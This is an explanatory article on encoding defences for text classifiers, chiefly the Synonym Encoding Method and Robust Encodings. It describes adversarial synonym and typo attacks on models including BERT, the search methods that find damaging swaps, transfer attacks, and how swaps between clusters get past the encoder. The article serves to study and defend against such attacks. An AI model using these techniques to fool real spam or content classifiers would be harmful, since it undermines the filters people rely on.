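# Encoding defences for text classifiers: synonym encoding and other mappings applied before the model

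## Altered text and the idea of an encoder in front of the classifier

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of classes: spam or not spam, a favourable film review or an unfavourable one, world news or sport. People who want to get a text past such a program can often manage it by misspelling a word or swapping in a synonym, and human readers mostly take the altered text just as they took the original. An encoding defence puts a mapping between the raw text and the classifier, so that many variants of a text reach the classifier as the same input. The mapping is the encoder, written E, and the model behind it is the downstream classifier, written g. (Engineers also use "encoder" for one half of certain neural networks, which is a different thing.)

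A classifier computes with numbers, so it first turns text into vectors. It splits the text into tokens, which are whole words in older models. In models such as BERT, a language model from 2018 that researchers train further for a particular task, the tokens are subwords, frequent fragments that the program can combine into rarer words. A table holds a vector, or list of numbers, for each token. A neural network combines these vectors into one score per class, a last step turns the scores into probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest probability. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the simplest such networks, built for film reviews. It averages the vectors of all the words and passes the average through two small layers to get a single number for or against the film.

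In this arrangement, only training can lead the model to treat a word and its synonym alike. "Funny" and "laughable" have separate rows, so swapping one for the other changes the network's input, and can change the label if the prediction depended heavily on that word. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*. Their classifier rated a review that called a film "funny as hell" as positive with a probability of 96.72%. Replacing only "funny" with "laughable" changed the output to negative, with a probability of 74.78%. The review still ends by highly recommending the film, though "laughable" is arguably the less kind word.

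A typo works differently, by turning a familiar word into a string the model may not recognise. *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition* (Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton, 2019) gives the example of the review "A triumph, relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" flipped its label from positive to negative. A word-level model has no embedding for "beuatiful", so it uses the one vector shared by all out-of-vocabulary words and loses the most telling word in the sentence. Pruthi and colleagues found that subword models are less safe, even though they split the string into fragments and so keep some of the word. Every different typo produces different fragments, which gives an attacker more inputs to choose from. One well-chosen typo per review cut BERT's accuracy from 90.3% to 45.8%, and a word-level network's from 79.2%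 to 58.6%.

Such figures count as failures of the model only if the original labels still fit the altered texts, which they mostly do. In *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues showed 100 reviews with swapped synonyms to 20 volunteers, and 92.3% of the answers matched the original label. Pruthi and colleagues found that 48 of 50 misspelled reviews kept their sentiment, compared with 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

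These models are old, and newer ones cope better with some of this. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025), reviewing work on misspellings, reports that GPT-4 was the most resilient of the models tested and close to human readers. Synonyms seem to be a harder problem. *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) reports that typos measurably lowered the accuracy of a large language model that marks student answers, and that synonym substitution did the most damage of all the changes tried. Some of that damage came from poor substitutes, which changed the meaning or broke the grammar in some of the wrongly failed answers. In *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026), replacing 30% of the eligible words with synonyms had a limited effect on classifiers of medical papers, and their performance fell further as the share rose. Both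 experiments applied changes indiscriminately, whereas an attacker would search for the most damaging ones.

### How many altered texts there are, and how an attack searches them

To measure a defence, one must first fix which alterations the attacker may use. Write a text as a sequence of words, x = (x₁, …, x_L), and let B(xᵢ) be the set of permitted forms of the i-th word, normally including the word itself. The perturbation set of the whole text contains every combination:

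B(x) = { (x′₁, …, x′_L) : x′ᵢ ∈ B(xᵢ) for every i }

The attacker chooses each word's form independently, so the number of possible texts is the product of the numbers of forms for each word, |B(x)| = |B(x₁)| × … × |B(x_L)|. For W words with T substitutes each, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020), in *Searching for a Search Method*, count (T + 1)^W − 1 altered texts. Twenty words with eight synonyms each give about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ altered texts.

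The number of variants grows even faster with typos. Jones, Jia and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Encodings*, let an attacker make one edit in every word: insert, delete or replace a letter, or swap two neighbouring letters, as long as the first and last letters stay the same. For "was" this allows 51 insertions, one deletion and 25 replacements, which with the word itself makes 78 forms. "The" also has 78, "movie" 182 and "miserable" 390, so the four-word sentence "the movie was miserable" has 78 × 182 × 78 × 390 = 431,842,320 variants. Under these rules the short film reviews in a standard test set have 10⁹⁷ variants each on average; under the narrower rules of Pruthi and colleagues, with typos in at most two words, they have about five million. A robustness figure therefore means little unless the reader knows which B(x) was used. For synonyms in full-length reviews from the film site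 IMDB, Jia and colleagues report a median of 10³¹ variants and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

An attacker cannot try all 10³¹ reviews, so the attack uses a search. It submits a text with a word replaced, checks the probability that the model gives to the correct label, and keeps replacements that lower it. It continues until the predicted label changes or no options remain. Tests of synonym defences often use three searches. The greedy search algorithm (GSA) chooses the replacement that lowers the probability most at each step. The genetic algorithm (GA) of Alzantot and colleagues keeps a population of altered texts, recombines the more successful ones and alters them again. Probability weighted word saliency (PWWS), from Ren and colleagues, ranks words by combining how much the prediction depends on each word with how much its best synonym would lower the probability, then replaces them in that order.

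### Four measures of accuracy

Jones and colleagues define the measures that most of the later comparisons use. Let (x, y) be a text and its correct label, drawn at random from the task, and let Pr be the share of such pairs for which a statement holds.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Standard accuracy | Pr[ f(x) = y ] | unaltered texts classified correctly |
| Robust accuracy | Pr[ f(x′) = y for every x′ in B(x) ] | texts classified correctly under every permitted alteration |
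| Attack accuracy | Pr[ f(a(x)) = y ], with a(x) in B(x) | texts still classified correctly after the search a |
| Certified accuracy | Pr[ u(x, y) = 0 ] | texts for which a proof rules out any error |

In the last row, u(x, y) is a computed upper bound on the worst error anywhere in B(x), where a correct answer counts as 0 and a wrong one as 1. The four stand in a fixed order:

certified accuracy ≤ robust accuracy ≤ attack accuracy

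The right-hand inequality holds because a(x) is a member of B(x), so a model that is right on all of B(x) is also right on a(x). A model that is right on a(x) may still be wrong on a variant that the search never tried. The left-hand inequality holds because an upper bound of zero rules out any error, while a bound above zero may be loose and so does not prove that there is one. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed standard accuracy if the unaltered text belongs to B(x).

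The gap between attack accuracy and robust accuracy can be wide. Yoo and colleagues ran several searches against the same BERT model, using the same Yelp reviews and permitted synonyms. PWWS changed the model's prediction on 58.2% of the reviews it attacked, the genetic algorithm on 62.1%, and particle swarm optimisation on 74.9%. Testing with PWWS alone would have suggested that the model withstood attack on 41.8% of the reviews. The true figure is at most 25.1%, since another search might change still more predictions. Particle swarm optimisation needed about 29,000 queries per review on average, against about 400 for PWWS, which explains why many papers report the weaker test.

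Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, use the terms nominal, adversarial, oracle and verified accuracy, which correspond to standard, attack, robust and certified accuracy. Their example sentence, "you 've seen them a million times .", has 2,951 variants with up to three typos, each replacing a character with a neighbour on the keyboard. These are few enough to check one by one for oracle accuracy. Their certification method instead passes a region containing all the variants through the network, which takes as much computation as two passes.

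### Why identical encodings give identical predictions

An encoding defence goes after the size of B(x) itself. The whole system is the composition

f(x) = g(E(x))

where E turns a text into an encoding, often just another string of words, and g predicts a label from it. Training is ordinary training, except that g sees E(x) in place of x throughout. The fact on which everything rests takes two lines to prove:

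Suppose E(x′) = E(x).
Then f(x′) = g(E(x′)) = g(E(x)) = f(x).

The argument holds for any classifier g, provided that E and g each always return the same output for the same input. The classifier may be an average of word vectors or a very large network, well or badly trained, and two texts with the same encoding will still get the same label as each other, even if its weights change. For example, if E replaces both "funny" and "laughable" with "funny", the two versions of the review by Ren and colleagues are the same string when they reach g.

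When E maps B(x) to a few encodings instead of one, we can list them and run g on each. If there are nine encodings, nine runs determine whether the system is right on all of B(x), however many variants it contains. Jones and colleagues compute exact robust accuracies in this way, where most other work gives only an upper or lower bound.

The proof guarantees that g gives the same label to every variant that shares an encoding, but that label may be wrong for all of them. An encoder that mapped all texts to one symbol would satisfy the condition, but g would then give every text the same label. The hard part is choosing an E that merges the variants an attacker can produce while keeping apart texts that need different labels.

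The main alternative is adversarial training, which leaves the inputs different and teaches g to give them the same label. The developer generates altered texts, attaches the original labels and adds them to the training data. The model has to learn to treat x and x′ alike, and what it learns may not carry over to variants outside the training set. Alzantot and colleagues added 1,000 attacked reviews to the training data, and the resulting model classified nearly all of those 1,000 correctly but was no more robust on the test set. This is weak evidence against the method, since 1,000 examples is a small number and Ren and colleagues reported gains from the same procedure with their own attack. When x and x′ share an encoding, g receives the same input for both, so their agreement does not depend on how well training generalises.

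### From disguised spam to word clusters

The idea is older than the attacks on neural networks. Spam filters of the early 2000s classified messages by their words, and spammers responded by writing "v1@gra" and "m0rt gage". Lee and Ng (2005), in *Spam Deobfuscation using a Hidden Markov Model*, pointed out that a filter could learn any particular disguise from a few examples but could not be trained on all of them, because the ways to disguise a word are practically unlimited. They proposed undoing the disguises before filtering. Their decoder treats the visible characters as noisy observations of hidden letters and looks for the most probable sequence of intended words, using a dictionary of 45,475 words. On 606 lines of real spam, it recovered 796 of 849 disguised words.

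Lee and Ng measured recovered words but did not report how much better a spam filter performed on the decoded text. Their examples also show a problem that later encoders share. The decoder could only output dictionary words, so it turned "dieting" into "editing" and "corvette" into "corbett", and it rendered a garbled promise that the sender "can guarantee" low rates as "the cuban guarantee". The decoder was also slow. Lee, Jeong and Choi (2007), in *Dynamically Weighted Hidden Markov Model for Spam Deobfuscation*, judged that the model had too many internal states for practical use and merged those that behaved alike.

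Pruthi and colleagues brought the scheme to neural classifiers in 2019. They replaced the hidden Markov model with a neural word recogniser, which learns to restore words from artificially corrupted text, and placed it in front of BERT and several smaller networks. *A Survey of Adversarial Defences and Robustness in NLP* (Goyal, Doddapaneni and colleagues, 2022) puts defences that identify and correct alterations in their own branch of its taxonomy, separate from adversarial training and certification.

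A recogniser still has to guess which word the writer meant, and a wrong guess can give the attacker a new input to g. The condition E(x′) = E(x) is less demanding, because the encoding need not be the original text. Two methods take advantage of this by grouping words in advance and giving each group, or cluster, a single code. The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM), from *Natural Language Adversarial Defense through Synonym Encoding* by Wang, Jin and colleagues (2019), clusters words of similar meaning, and Robust Encodings (RobEn), by Jones and colleagues (2020), clusters words that a typo could confuse.

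## Synonym encoding: clustering words of similar meaning

The Synonym Encoding Method (SEM) is a lookup table that assigns a code to each word in a dictionary. Wang and colleagues fill in the table before training any classifier, and the encoder then replaces each word of a text with its code. In their introductory example, replacing "unique" with "sole" changed a classifier's prediction for a film review from positive (99.7% probability) to negative (86.2%). If the table groups the two words under the same code, the swap doesn't change the classifier's input. Grouping words requires a numerical measure of how close they are in meaning.

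### Word vectors that keep antonyms apart

SEM uses the distance between word vectors, starting from GloVe, a widely used set of vectors based on counts of which words occur near one another in a large collection of text. Words with similar surroundings get similar vectors. Synonyms have similar surroundings, but so do antonyms, since people discuss expensive and inexpensive restaurants in similar sentences. Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016), in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, found that the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe were "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". An encoder that clustered these vectors could give "expensive" and "inexpensive" the same code, and the classifier could then confuse a complaint about a high price with praise for a low one.

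Counter-fitting, their remedy, moves the vectors. It takes a list S of synonym pairs and a list A of antonym pairs, and it measures distance as d = 1 − cos, which is 0 for two vectors that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. Let v be the old vectors and v′ the new ones. Counter-fitting looks for the v′ that minimise the sum of three penalties, all with equal weight:

| Penalty | Summed over | Effect |
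|---|---|---|
| max(0, 1 − d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ)) | antonym pairs (i, j) in A | pushes antonyms apart until they are at right angles |
| d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) | synonym pairs (i, j) in S | pulls synonyms together |
| max(0, d(v′ᵢ, v′ⱼ) − d(vᵢ, vⱼ)) | words i and their neighbours j within 0.2 in the old space | keeps old neighbours from drifting apart |

Without the last penalty, moving a word towards a synonym would lose what GloVe had learned about its other neighbours. The optimisation takes less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues took synonym and antonym pairs from the Paraphrase Database, and more antonym pairs from WordNet, a hand-made database of word senses. These gave 31,828 synonym pairs and 12,802 antonym pairs for a vocabulary of 76,427 words. On average, a word appears in fewer than one synonym pair, so GloVe still determines most of its neighbours.

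The counter-fitted vectors agree better with human judgement. On SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning, the rank correlation rose from 0.41 for plain GloVe to 0.58. Individual annotators reach 0.78 on average. Antonyms helped more than synonyms, with WordNet's antonyms alone raising the correlation to 0.52 and the Paraphrase Database's synonyms alone raising it to 0.46. After counter-fitting, the neighbours of "British" still include related words that are not synonyms, such as "London" and "BBC". With a different set of starting vectors, counter-fitting corrected four of the eight worst false synonyms, but "bride" and "groom" still came out too similar, as did "breakfast" and "dinner".

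*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (2017) introduces Attract-Repel, a successor to counter-fitting. When it moves a pair of word vectors, Attract-Repel considers how the pair relates to other word vectors, whereas counter-fitting considers only the pair itself. SEM and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues still used the counter-fitted GloVe vectors.

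### How the encoder assigns codes

The synonym set Syn(w, δ, k) contains up to k of the words nearest to w, all with vectors less than δ from that of w. Wang and colleagues use straight-line distance, with δ = 0.5 and k = 10. For vectors of length one, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of about 29 degrees. A word in a sparse part of the space may have no synonyms under this definition, and the encoder then leaves it unchanged.

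The algorithm passes through the dictionary once:

1. Sort the words from the most frequent in the dataset to the rarest. No word has a code yet.
2. Take the next word w. If it already has a code, skip it.
3. If any words in Syn(w, δ, k) have codes, give w the code of the nearest of them. If none has, make w its own code.
4. Give the code of w to every word in Syn(w, δ, k) that still lacks one, and go back to step 2.

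The code of a cluster is always its most frequent member. When a word w becomes its own code, every word earlier in the list already has a code, because a visit never leaves a word without one. Any word that later receives the code w must therefore come after w in the list, so it is rarer. The encoded text thus still consists of English words, mostly common ones. Attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones. In the sample attacks that Wang and colleagues print, "warm" becomes "tepid", "worst" becomes "harshest" and a "provoking storyline" becomes an "igniting" one.

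None of these four steps uses a label, a gradient or a classifier. The synonyms come from the vectors, and the dataset supplies only a word list and its frequencies. A developer could therefore build the table before labelling any texts and put it in front of any classifier. The classifier then trains on the encoded texts with their original labels. At test time, the encoder does one table lookup per word. Training can become easier because the encoded text has fewer distinct words. Wang and colleagues report that, on their largest dataset, the classifiers converged faster with SEM than without it.

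Labels did influence the encoder's settings δ and k, which Wang and colleagues chose by training classifiers, attacking them and comparing their accuracy.

### Chains of synonyms

The clusters go wrong in a small example with four words on a line: A at 0, C at 0.4, D at 0.8 and B at 1.2. A is the most frequent word, followed by B, C and D. With δ = 0.5, each word's synonyms are the words directly next to it.

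| Word visited | What the algorithm does | Codes so far |
|---|---|---|
| A | its synonym C has no code, so A becomes its own code and passes it to C | A→A, C→A |
| B | its synonym D has no code, so B becomes its own code and passes it to D | A→A, C→A, B→B, D→B |
| C | already has a code: skip | no change |
| D | already has a code: skip | no change |

C and D are 0.4 apart, the same distance as A and C, so an attacker may swap one for the other. But C and D have different codes, so the swap changes the input to g. The proof about identical encodings does not apply, and the label may change.

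Suppose instead that D is absent and B is at 0.8. The algorithm visits A first, makes A its own code, and gives C the same code. B comes next and has no code, but its synonym C does, so B takes the code A. A and B now share a code although they are 0.8 apart, well outside the radius. No attacker limited to single swaps could replace A with B, so merging that pair adds no robustness, and g can no longer distinguish the two words.

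Both faults arise because sharing a code is transitive, while lying within 0.5 of each other is not. If A shares a code with C, and C with B, then A shares one with B, even though A and B may be more than 0.5 apart. A table that never separated two synonyms would have to put every chain of synonyms into one cluster, however long the chain, so keeping every cluster within the radius means cutting some chains, and each cut separates a pair of synonyms. SEM's radius limits the length of each link in a chain but not the width of a cluster. Whether SEM merges a chain or splits it depends on the order in which it visits the words. In the first example, 18 of the 24 possible orders put all four words in one cluster and six split them.

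Limiting each synonym set to k words can make synonymy one-way. Suppose k is ten and a common word has twenty words within the radius, so its set contains only the nearest ten. The fifteenth nearest may be a rare word with so few close neighbours that the common word is among its own nearest ten. An attacker who uses the same sets could then replace the rare word with the common one, but not the reverse. By contrast, words that share a code are always treated as synonyms in both directions.

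If a word is its own code, replacing it with any of its synonyms never changes the encoding. This is because a word becomes its own code only if none of its synonyms has a code yet, and all of them then receive its code. In the example on the line, an attacker therefore gains nothing by replacing A or B. Replacing words like C and D can change the encoding, because they received their code from another word and may have synonyms in a different cluster.

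This is probably why the visiting order matters. Words at the front of the list are most likely to become their own code, and frequent words make up most of any text, so sorting by frequency gives the guarantee to the words an attacker meets most often. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on film reviews by sorting only the n most frequent words and leaving the rest in arbitrary order. With no sorting, the encoder gave poor protection, though still better than no defence. Accuracy under attack rose quickly with n and was already good at 5,000 sorted words for the older networks and at 400 for BERT. Accuracy on unaltered reviews hardly changed.

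An earlier version of the same paper, *Natural Language Adversarial Attack and Defense in Word Level* (Wang, Jin and He, 2019), gave the algorithm without the sort. Wang, Jin and He judged that the order hardly mattered because replacing a word with a synonym usually leaves the prediction unchanged, and they thought a random order might even make the encoder harder to attack. Their reasoning works for an arbitrary synonym, but an attacker picks one that does change the prediction. Both versions report the same main results on film reviews, so the encoder used to produce them may have included the sort from the start.

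### The choice of radius and number of synonyms

Wang and colleagues varied the radius δ from 0 to 1.2 with k fixed at 10. At δ = 0, every word is its own code and there is no defence. Accuracy under attack rose steeply as δ increased, peaked at δ = 0.5 and then fell. When they varied k from 5 to 15 with δ fixed at 0.5, accuracy under attack peaked at k = 10 for the older networks, but k made little difference for BERT. Accuracy on unaltered text declined slightly as δ or k increased.

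They attribute the fall beyond 0.5 to semantic drift, meaning that larger clusters contain words that are not really synonyms. But drift should also hurt accuracy on unaltered text, and that declined only a little. The paper does not state whether the attacker's radius grew along with the encoder's. If it did, the attacks at large δ also had more words to choose from, which could explain part of the fall. The choice of attack may also matter, because Alzantot and colleagues used a radius of 0.5 for theirs, with a maximum of eight neighbours. The best setting for the defence thus matches the attack's own synonym list, and a different list might favour a different radius.

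### Accuracy under attack

The experiments used three datasets. IMDB has 25,000 film reviews for training and 25,000 for testing, half of them positive. AG's News has news articles in four classes, with 30,000 training articles per class. Yahoo! Answers has questions and answers on ten topics, with 140,000 training texts per topic. Wang and colleagues trained four classifiers on each dataset: a convolutional network (CNN), which detects phrases of three to five words that help indicate the class; an LSTM, which processes a text word by word and retains information from earlier words; a Bi-LSTM, which does this in both directions; and BERT. They attacked the classifiers with the greedy search, PWWS and the genetic algorithm, all using synonyms from the counter-fitted vectors.

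SEM brought the clearest gain on film reviews. PWWS cut the accuracy of an undefended Bi-LSTM from 88.2% to 1.8%, while the same kind of network with SEM in front kept 76.1% under the same attack. Its standard accuracy with SEM was 87.6%, a loss of 0.6 points. SEM's results were weakest on Yahoo! Answers, where the greedy search left the LSTM with 48.6% and the CNN with 49.4%. The table uses the greedy search throughout and gives figures in per cent. It compares SEM with adversarial training and interval bound propagation (IBP). IBP trains a network so that a proof of its robustness can cover every permitted substitution.

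| Dataset and classifier | Standard, undefended | Standard, SEM | Attacked, undefended | Attacked, adversarial training | Attacked, IBP | Attacked, SEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, CNN | 88.7 | 86.8 | 13.3 | 16.9 | 72.5 | 66.4 |
| IMDB, LSTM | 87.3 | 86.8 | 8.3 | 21.1 | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| IMDB, Bi-LSTM | 88.2 | 87.6 | 7.9 | 20.8 | 74.5 | 73.1 |
| IMDB, BERT | 92.3 | 89.5 | 24.5 | 34.4 | – | 89.3 |
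| AG's News, CNN | 92.3 | 89.7 | 45.5 | 55.5 | 86.0 | 80.0 |
| AG's News, LSTM | 92.6 | 90.9 | 35.0 | 58.5 | 79.5 | 85.5 |
| AG's News, Bi-LSTM | 92.5 | 91.4 | 40.0 | 55.5 | 79.0 | 87.5 |
| AG's News, BERT | 94.6 | 94.1 | 66.5 | 74.0 | – | 88.5 |
| Yahoo! Answers, CNN | 68.4 | 65.8 | 19.6 | 20.8 | 61.0 | 49.4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, LSTM | 71.6 | 69.0 | 27.6 | 30.5 | 30.0 | 48.6 |
| Yahoo! Answers, Bi-LSTM | 72.3 | 70.2 | 24.6 | 30.9 | 39.5 | 53.4 |
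| Yahoo! Answers, BERT | 77.7 | 76.2 | 31.3 | 41.8 | – | 66.8 |

SEM lowered standard accuracy only slightly in every case, by 0.5 to 2.8 points. It protected the models substantially but not completely. If SEM gave every permitted variant of a text the same encoding, accuracy under attack would equal standard accuracy. On IMDB, the greedy search still lowered accuracy by about 20 points for the CNN and 14 for the Bi-LSTM, so it must have found many swaps between clusters, like the swap of C for D.

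BERT, by contrast, lost almost no accuracy on IMDB, and all three attacks left it at exactly 89.3%. The encoder does not depend on the classifier, so much the same word swaps should get past it with BERT as with the CNN. The classifiers differ in how readily they change their label when a swap gets through. Undefended BERT was also harder to attack than the undefended CNN, so part of the 89.3% is due to BERT itself.

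The earlier version of the paper included a stronger attack, the improved genetic algorithm (IGA), which the final version leaves out. The original genetic algorithm changes each position in the text at most once. IGA may change the same position up to five times, each time choosing a synonym of the current word. On the line of four words, it could replace A with C and then C with D, and so leave A's cluster even though A is safe against any single swap. Against SEM on IMDB, IGA reduced the Bi-LSTM's accuracy to 69.3%, compared with 71.6% for the original genetic algorithm, and the CNN's to 65.1%. These further losses are modest given how much more freedom IGA has. Five steps of up to 0.5 can also produce a word far from the original meaning, so IGA uses a larger perturbation set than the other attacks, and its figures do not bound robust accuracy on the smaller set.

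### How precise the figures are

Each attack figure was measured on only 200 texts because the searches were too slow to run on more. Wang and colleagues report that the genetic algorithm needed 35 to 45 minutes to produce one altered text, and IGA needed six to ten. With 200 texts, sampling error alone can move a share of 85% by about five percentage points either way, and a share near 50% by about seven. Many of the differences between defences in the table are smaller than that.

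It is also unclear how some of the figures were calculated. All the attack figures on AG's News are multiples of 0.5%, as shares of 200 texts must be, but the 76.1% for the Bi-LSTM on IMDB is not. The nine attack figures for the undefended older networks on IMDB all match the share of 200 correctly classified reviews that were still classified correctly after the attack, multiplied by the standard accuracy. Several of the SEM figures fit neither calculation. This does not cast doubt on a gain from 1.8% to 76.1%, but it is a reason not to read much into the decimals.

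Results for SEM can differ by ten points or more between experiments. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2020), a group that overlaps with SEM's developers, attacked it again on 200 texts per dataset in *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method*. On Yahoo! Answers, the CNN with SEM kept 59.5% accuracy under the greedy search, compared with 49.4% in the original experiment. Two samples of 200 texts would rarely differ by that much through chance alone. The retrained CNN was also more accurate on unaltered text (70.0% compared with 65.8%), which accounts for some of the gap. The results changed even more between the two versions of the SEM paper. On AG's News, the CNN with SEM kept 63.9% under the greedy search in the earlier version and 80.0% in the final one, and the undefended CNN rose from 33.0% to 45.5%. Differences between training runs can therefore outweigh sampling error,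 and a single figure for SEM under a given attack is accurate to within perhaps ten points.

### The rival defences in the comparison

SEM beats adversarial training in every row of the table, usually by a wide margin, but the adversarial training was weak. Wang and colleagues used PWWS to generate altered texts equal in number to 10% of the training set, added them to the set and retrained the model. The retrained model has different weights from the one that PWWS attacked, so it may have different weak points. They acknowledge that adversarial training probably needs far more examples, and say they used so few because the attacks are slow.

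The fast gradient projection method removed that obstacle a year later. It computes the gradient of the loss once and uses it to estimate which synonym would do the most damage at each position, where a greedy search has to query the model for every candidate. Wang and colleagues found it about 20 times faster than the next fastest attack. That is fast enough to attack every training text during training, always against the current weights. On AG's News, apparently with the same 200 test texts, the greedy search gave these results, in per cent:

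| Defence | CNN | LSTM | Bi-LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5 | 35.0 | 40.0 |
| Adversarial training, 10% added examples | 55.5 | 58.5 | 55.5 |
| Adversarial training, fresh examples | 77.5 | 83.0 | 86.0 |
| SEM | 80.0 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Fresh examples and matched scores | 88.0 | 88.0 | 87.5 |

SEM led the 10% version by 24 to 32 points. Its lead over adversarial training with fresh examples was 2.5 points or less, well within sampling error. The method in the last row also penalises the model for scoring an original text and its altered version differently. It matched SEM on the Bi-LSTM and was ahead on the other two networks, most clearly on the CNN. Its standard accuracy was also higher on all three networks, for instance 91.8% compared with 89.7% on the CNN. The original claim that SEM far outperforms adversarial training is therefore true only for the weak 10% version. SEM still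 has a practical advantage because it needs no attack during training.

The comparison with IBP is also less favourable than the paper's summary suggests. Wang and colleagues write that SEM was the most robust defence on the LSTM, Bi-LSTM and BERT models on all three datasets. But their results show IBP ahead for the Bi-LSTM on IMDB under two of the three attacks, by 74.5% to 73.1% under the greedy search and by 72.5% to 71.6% under the genetic algorithm. These margins are too small to separate the two methods. On the CNN, IBP was ahead in eight of nine comparisons, by as much as 11.6 points on Yahoo! Answers. Wang and colleagues did not test IBP on BERT because existing certification methods did not scale to a model of that size.

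IBP's robustness came with much lower accuracy on unaltered text. Its standard accuracy on IMDB was 78% to 80%, compared with 87% to 88% for SEM on the same networks, and on Yahoo! Answers the LSTM trained with IBP fell to 51.2%. On these numbers, a user who expects few attacks would prefer SEM, even where IBP holds up better under attack. Once IBP has produced a robust CNN, though, its accuracy barely depends on the attack. The accuracy of the CNN with SEM on Yahoo! Answers ranged from 49.4% to 59.2% across the three attacks, so a fourth attack might push it lower.

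### Altered texts built against another model

Many attackers cannot query the classifier they want to deceive, but they can train a substitute, attack it and submit the altered texts to the target, hoping they work there too. Wang and colleagues tested this on AG's News by attacking undefended classifiers and passing the altered texts to defended ones. Texts that the greedy search built against the undefended CNN lowered the undefended LSTM's accuracy to 80.0%. The LSTM with SEM classified 90.5% of them correctly, the same as its score on the 200 unaltered texts in the repeat experiment. The CNN with SEM scored 87.0%, compared with 87.5% on the unaltered texts. When the greedy search attacked the CNN with SEM directly, accuracy fell to 80.0%. Swapping a word for one in another cluster can still cause an error, but an attack on a different model seldom finds the swaps that do.

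SEM brought no such benefit to BERT. Undefended BERT correctly classified between 90.5% and 93.5% of the texts built to fool the other networks, while BERT with SEM correctly classified between 90.5% and 91.0%. The small loss in standard accuracy slightly outweighed the protection. Adversarial training did best, with 94.5% to 95.5%, even in its weak 10% form.

AG's News is a fairly easy test, and how well SEM blocks transferred attacks varies a good deal with the dataset. In the earlier version of the paper, the transfer experiment used Yahoo! Answers instead. The three older networks with SEM scored between 49.0% and 67.4% on the altered texts, with standard accuracies of 66% to 70%. The lowest scores came from the CNN, on texts built against the Bi-LSTM. SEM still beat adversarial training in most cases, though often by only a few points.

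### Whether the clusters preserve meaning

SEM may cluster words that differ in ways that matter, or that are synonyms only in some contexts. To answer this objection, Wang and colleagues replaced 10% of the words in AG's News test articles with arbitrary words from the dictionary, and the accuracy of an undefended CNN fell by only 2.4%. They conclude that text classifiers tolerate such interference and that imperfect clusters do little harm.

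The experiment shows that a news classifier can still label most articles correctly when a random tenth of the words are replaced with arbitrary ones. An article about football contains dozens of words that point to sport, so losing a few at random leaves plenty. Since the arbitrary replacements did not preserve the articles' meaning, accuracy on this task is a poor gauge of preserved meaning. The classifier also tolerates random replacements far better than worst-case ones. The same kind of CNN fell from 92.3% to 45.5% accuracy when the greedy search chose the replacements, even though those were near-synonyms.

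Unlike random noise, an encoder's errors are also systematic. If the table merges two words that a task needs to keep apart, it merges them in every text, at training and at test time. The small losses in standard accuracy are better evidence of how much these errors matter than the random swaps are, because they come from using the actual clusters. They suggest that the clusters keep nearly everything needed to sort film reviews into positive and negative, or news into four broad subjects. A task that depends on finer distinctions, such as telling mild criticism from severe, could lose more accuracy.

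What the neighbourhoods contain is a separate matter, on which there is direct evidence. Chiang and Lee (2022), in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, took words that a synonym attack had replaced in AG's News articles and looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of each in the counter-fitted GloVe vectors. They then checked every neighbour against WordNet:

| Relation to the original word | Average number among 30 neighbours |
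|---|---|
| Synonym in the sense that the article used | 0.22 |
| Synonym in some other sense | 1.01 |
| Another form of the same word | 1.55 |
| Antonym | 0 |
| None of these | 27.22 |

Counter-fitting achieved its main purpose, since no antonyms were left. But hardly any of the neighbours were synonyms according to WordNet, and Chiang and Lee describe most of the rest as unrelated words. This is consistent with the small number of synonym pairs used in counter-fitting. SEM should do better than the table suggests, because it takes at most ten neighbours and only those within a distance of 0.5. WordNet's definition of a synonym is also narrow. For "recommend" in the sense of speaking well of something, it lists only "commend". Even so, many clusters probably contain words that are merely related, as "British" and "London" are.

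Better vectors of this kind would not solve the problem of words with more than one sense. In a film review, "I highly recommend it" is praise. When a travel agent recommends staying at home, the verb means something closer to "urge", and WordNet lists "urge" and "advocate" as synonyms for that sense. The genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues takes some account of context by ranking the candidate words with a language model and keeping the four that best fit the surrounding sentence. SEM has one entry for "recommend" and looks it up without using the rest of the sentence, so the word gets the same code in both examples.

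## Clustering words to withstand typos

SEM can list every word that an attacker may use, because the synonyms come from a dictionary. Most typos are strings that no dictionary contains. Jones and colleagues therefore built RobEn from a table for real words and a rule for all other strings. Like SEM, it encodes each word separately:

E(x) = (π(x₁), …, π(x_L))

Here π maps a single word or string to its code. The attacker may make one edit inside every word, under the rules described earlier, so the first and last letters stay in place.

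### Words that share a typo

The table covers the 100,000 most frequent words in the Corpus of Contemporary American English that also have a GloVe vector. GloVe only filters the word list, since RobEn ignores meaning. RobEn clusters words by spelling, and two words conflict when an attacker can turn both into the same string. For example, an attacker can produce "aut" by inserting a letter into "at" or deleting one from "aunt". If "at" and "aunt" have different codes, the code for "aut" can match only one of them, so the typo changes the encoding of the other word.

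Jones and colleagues represent these conflicts as a graph. Each vocabulary word is a point, and a line joins two words if some string is a permitted form of both. A word is one of its own permitted forms, so the graph also joins pairs like "from" and "form", where one real word is a typo of the other.

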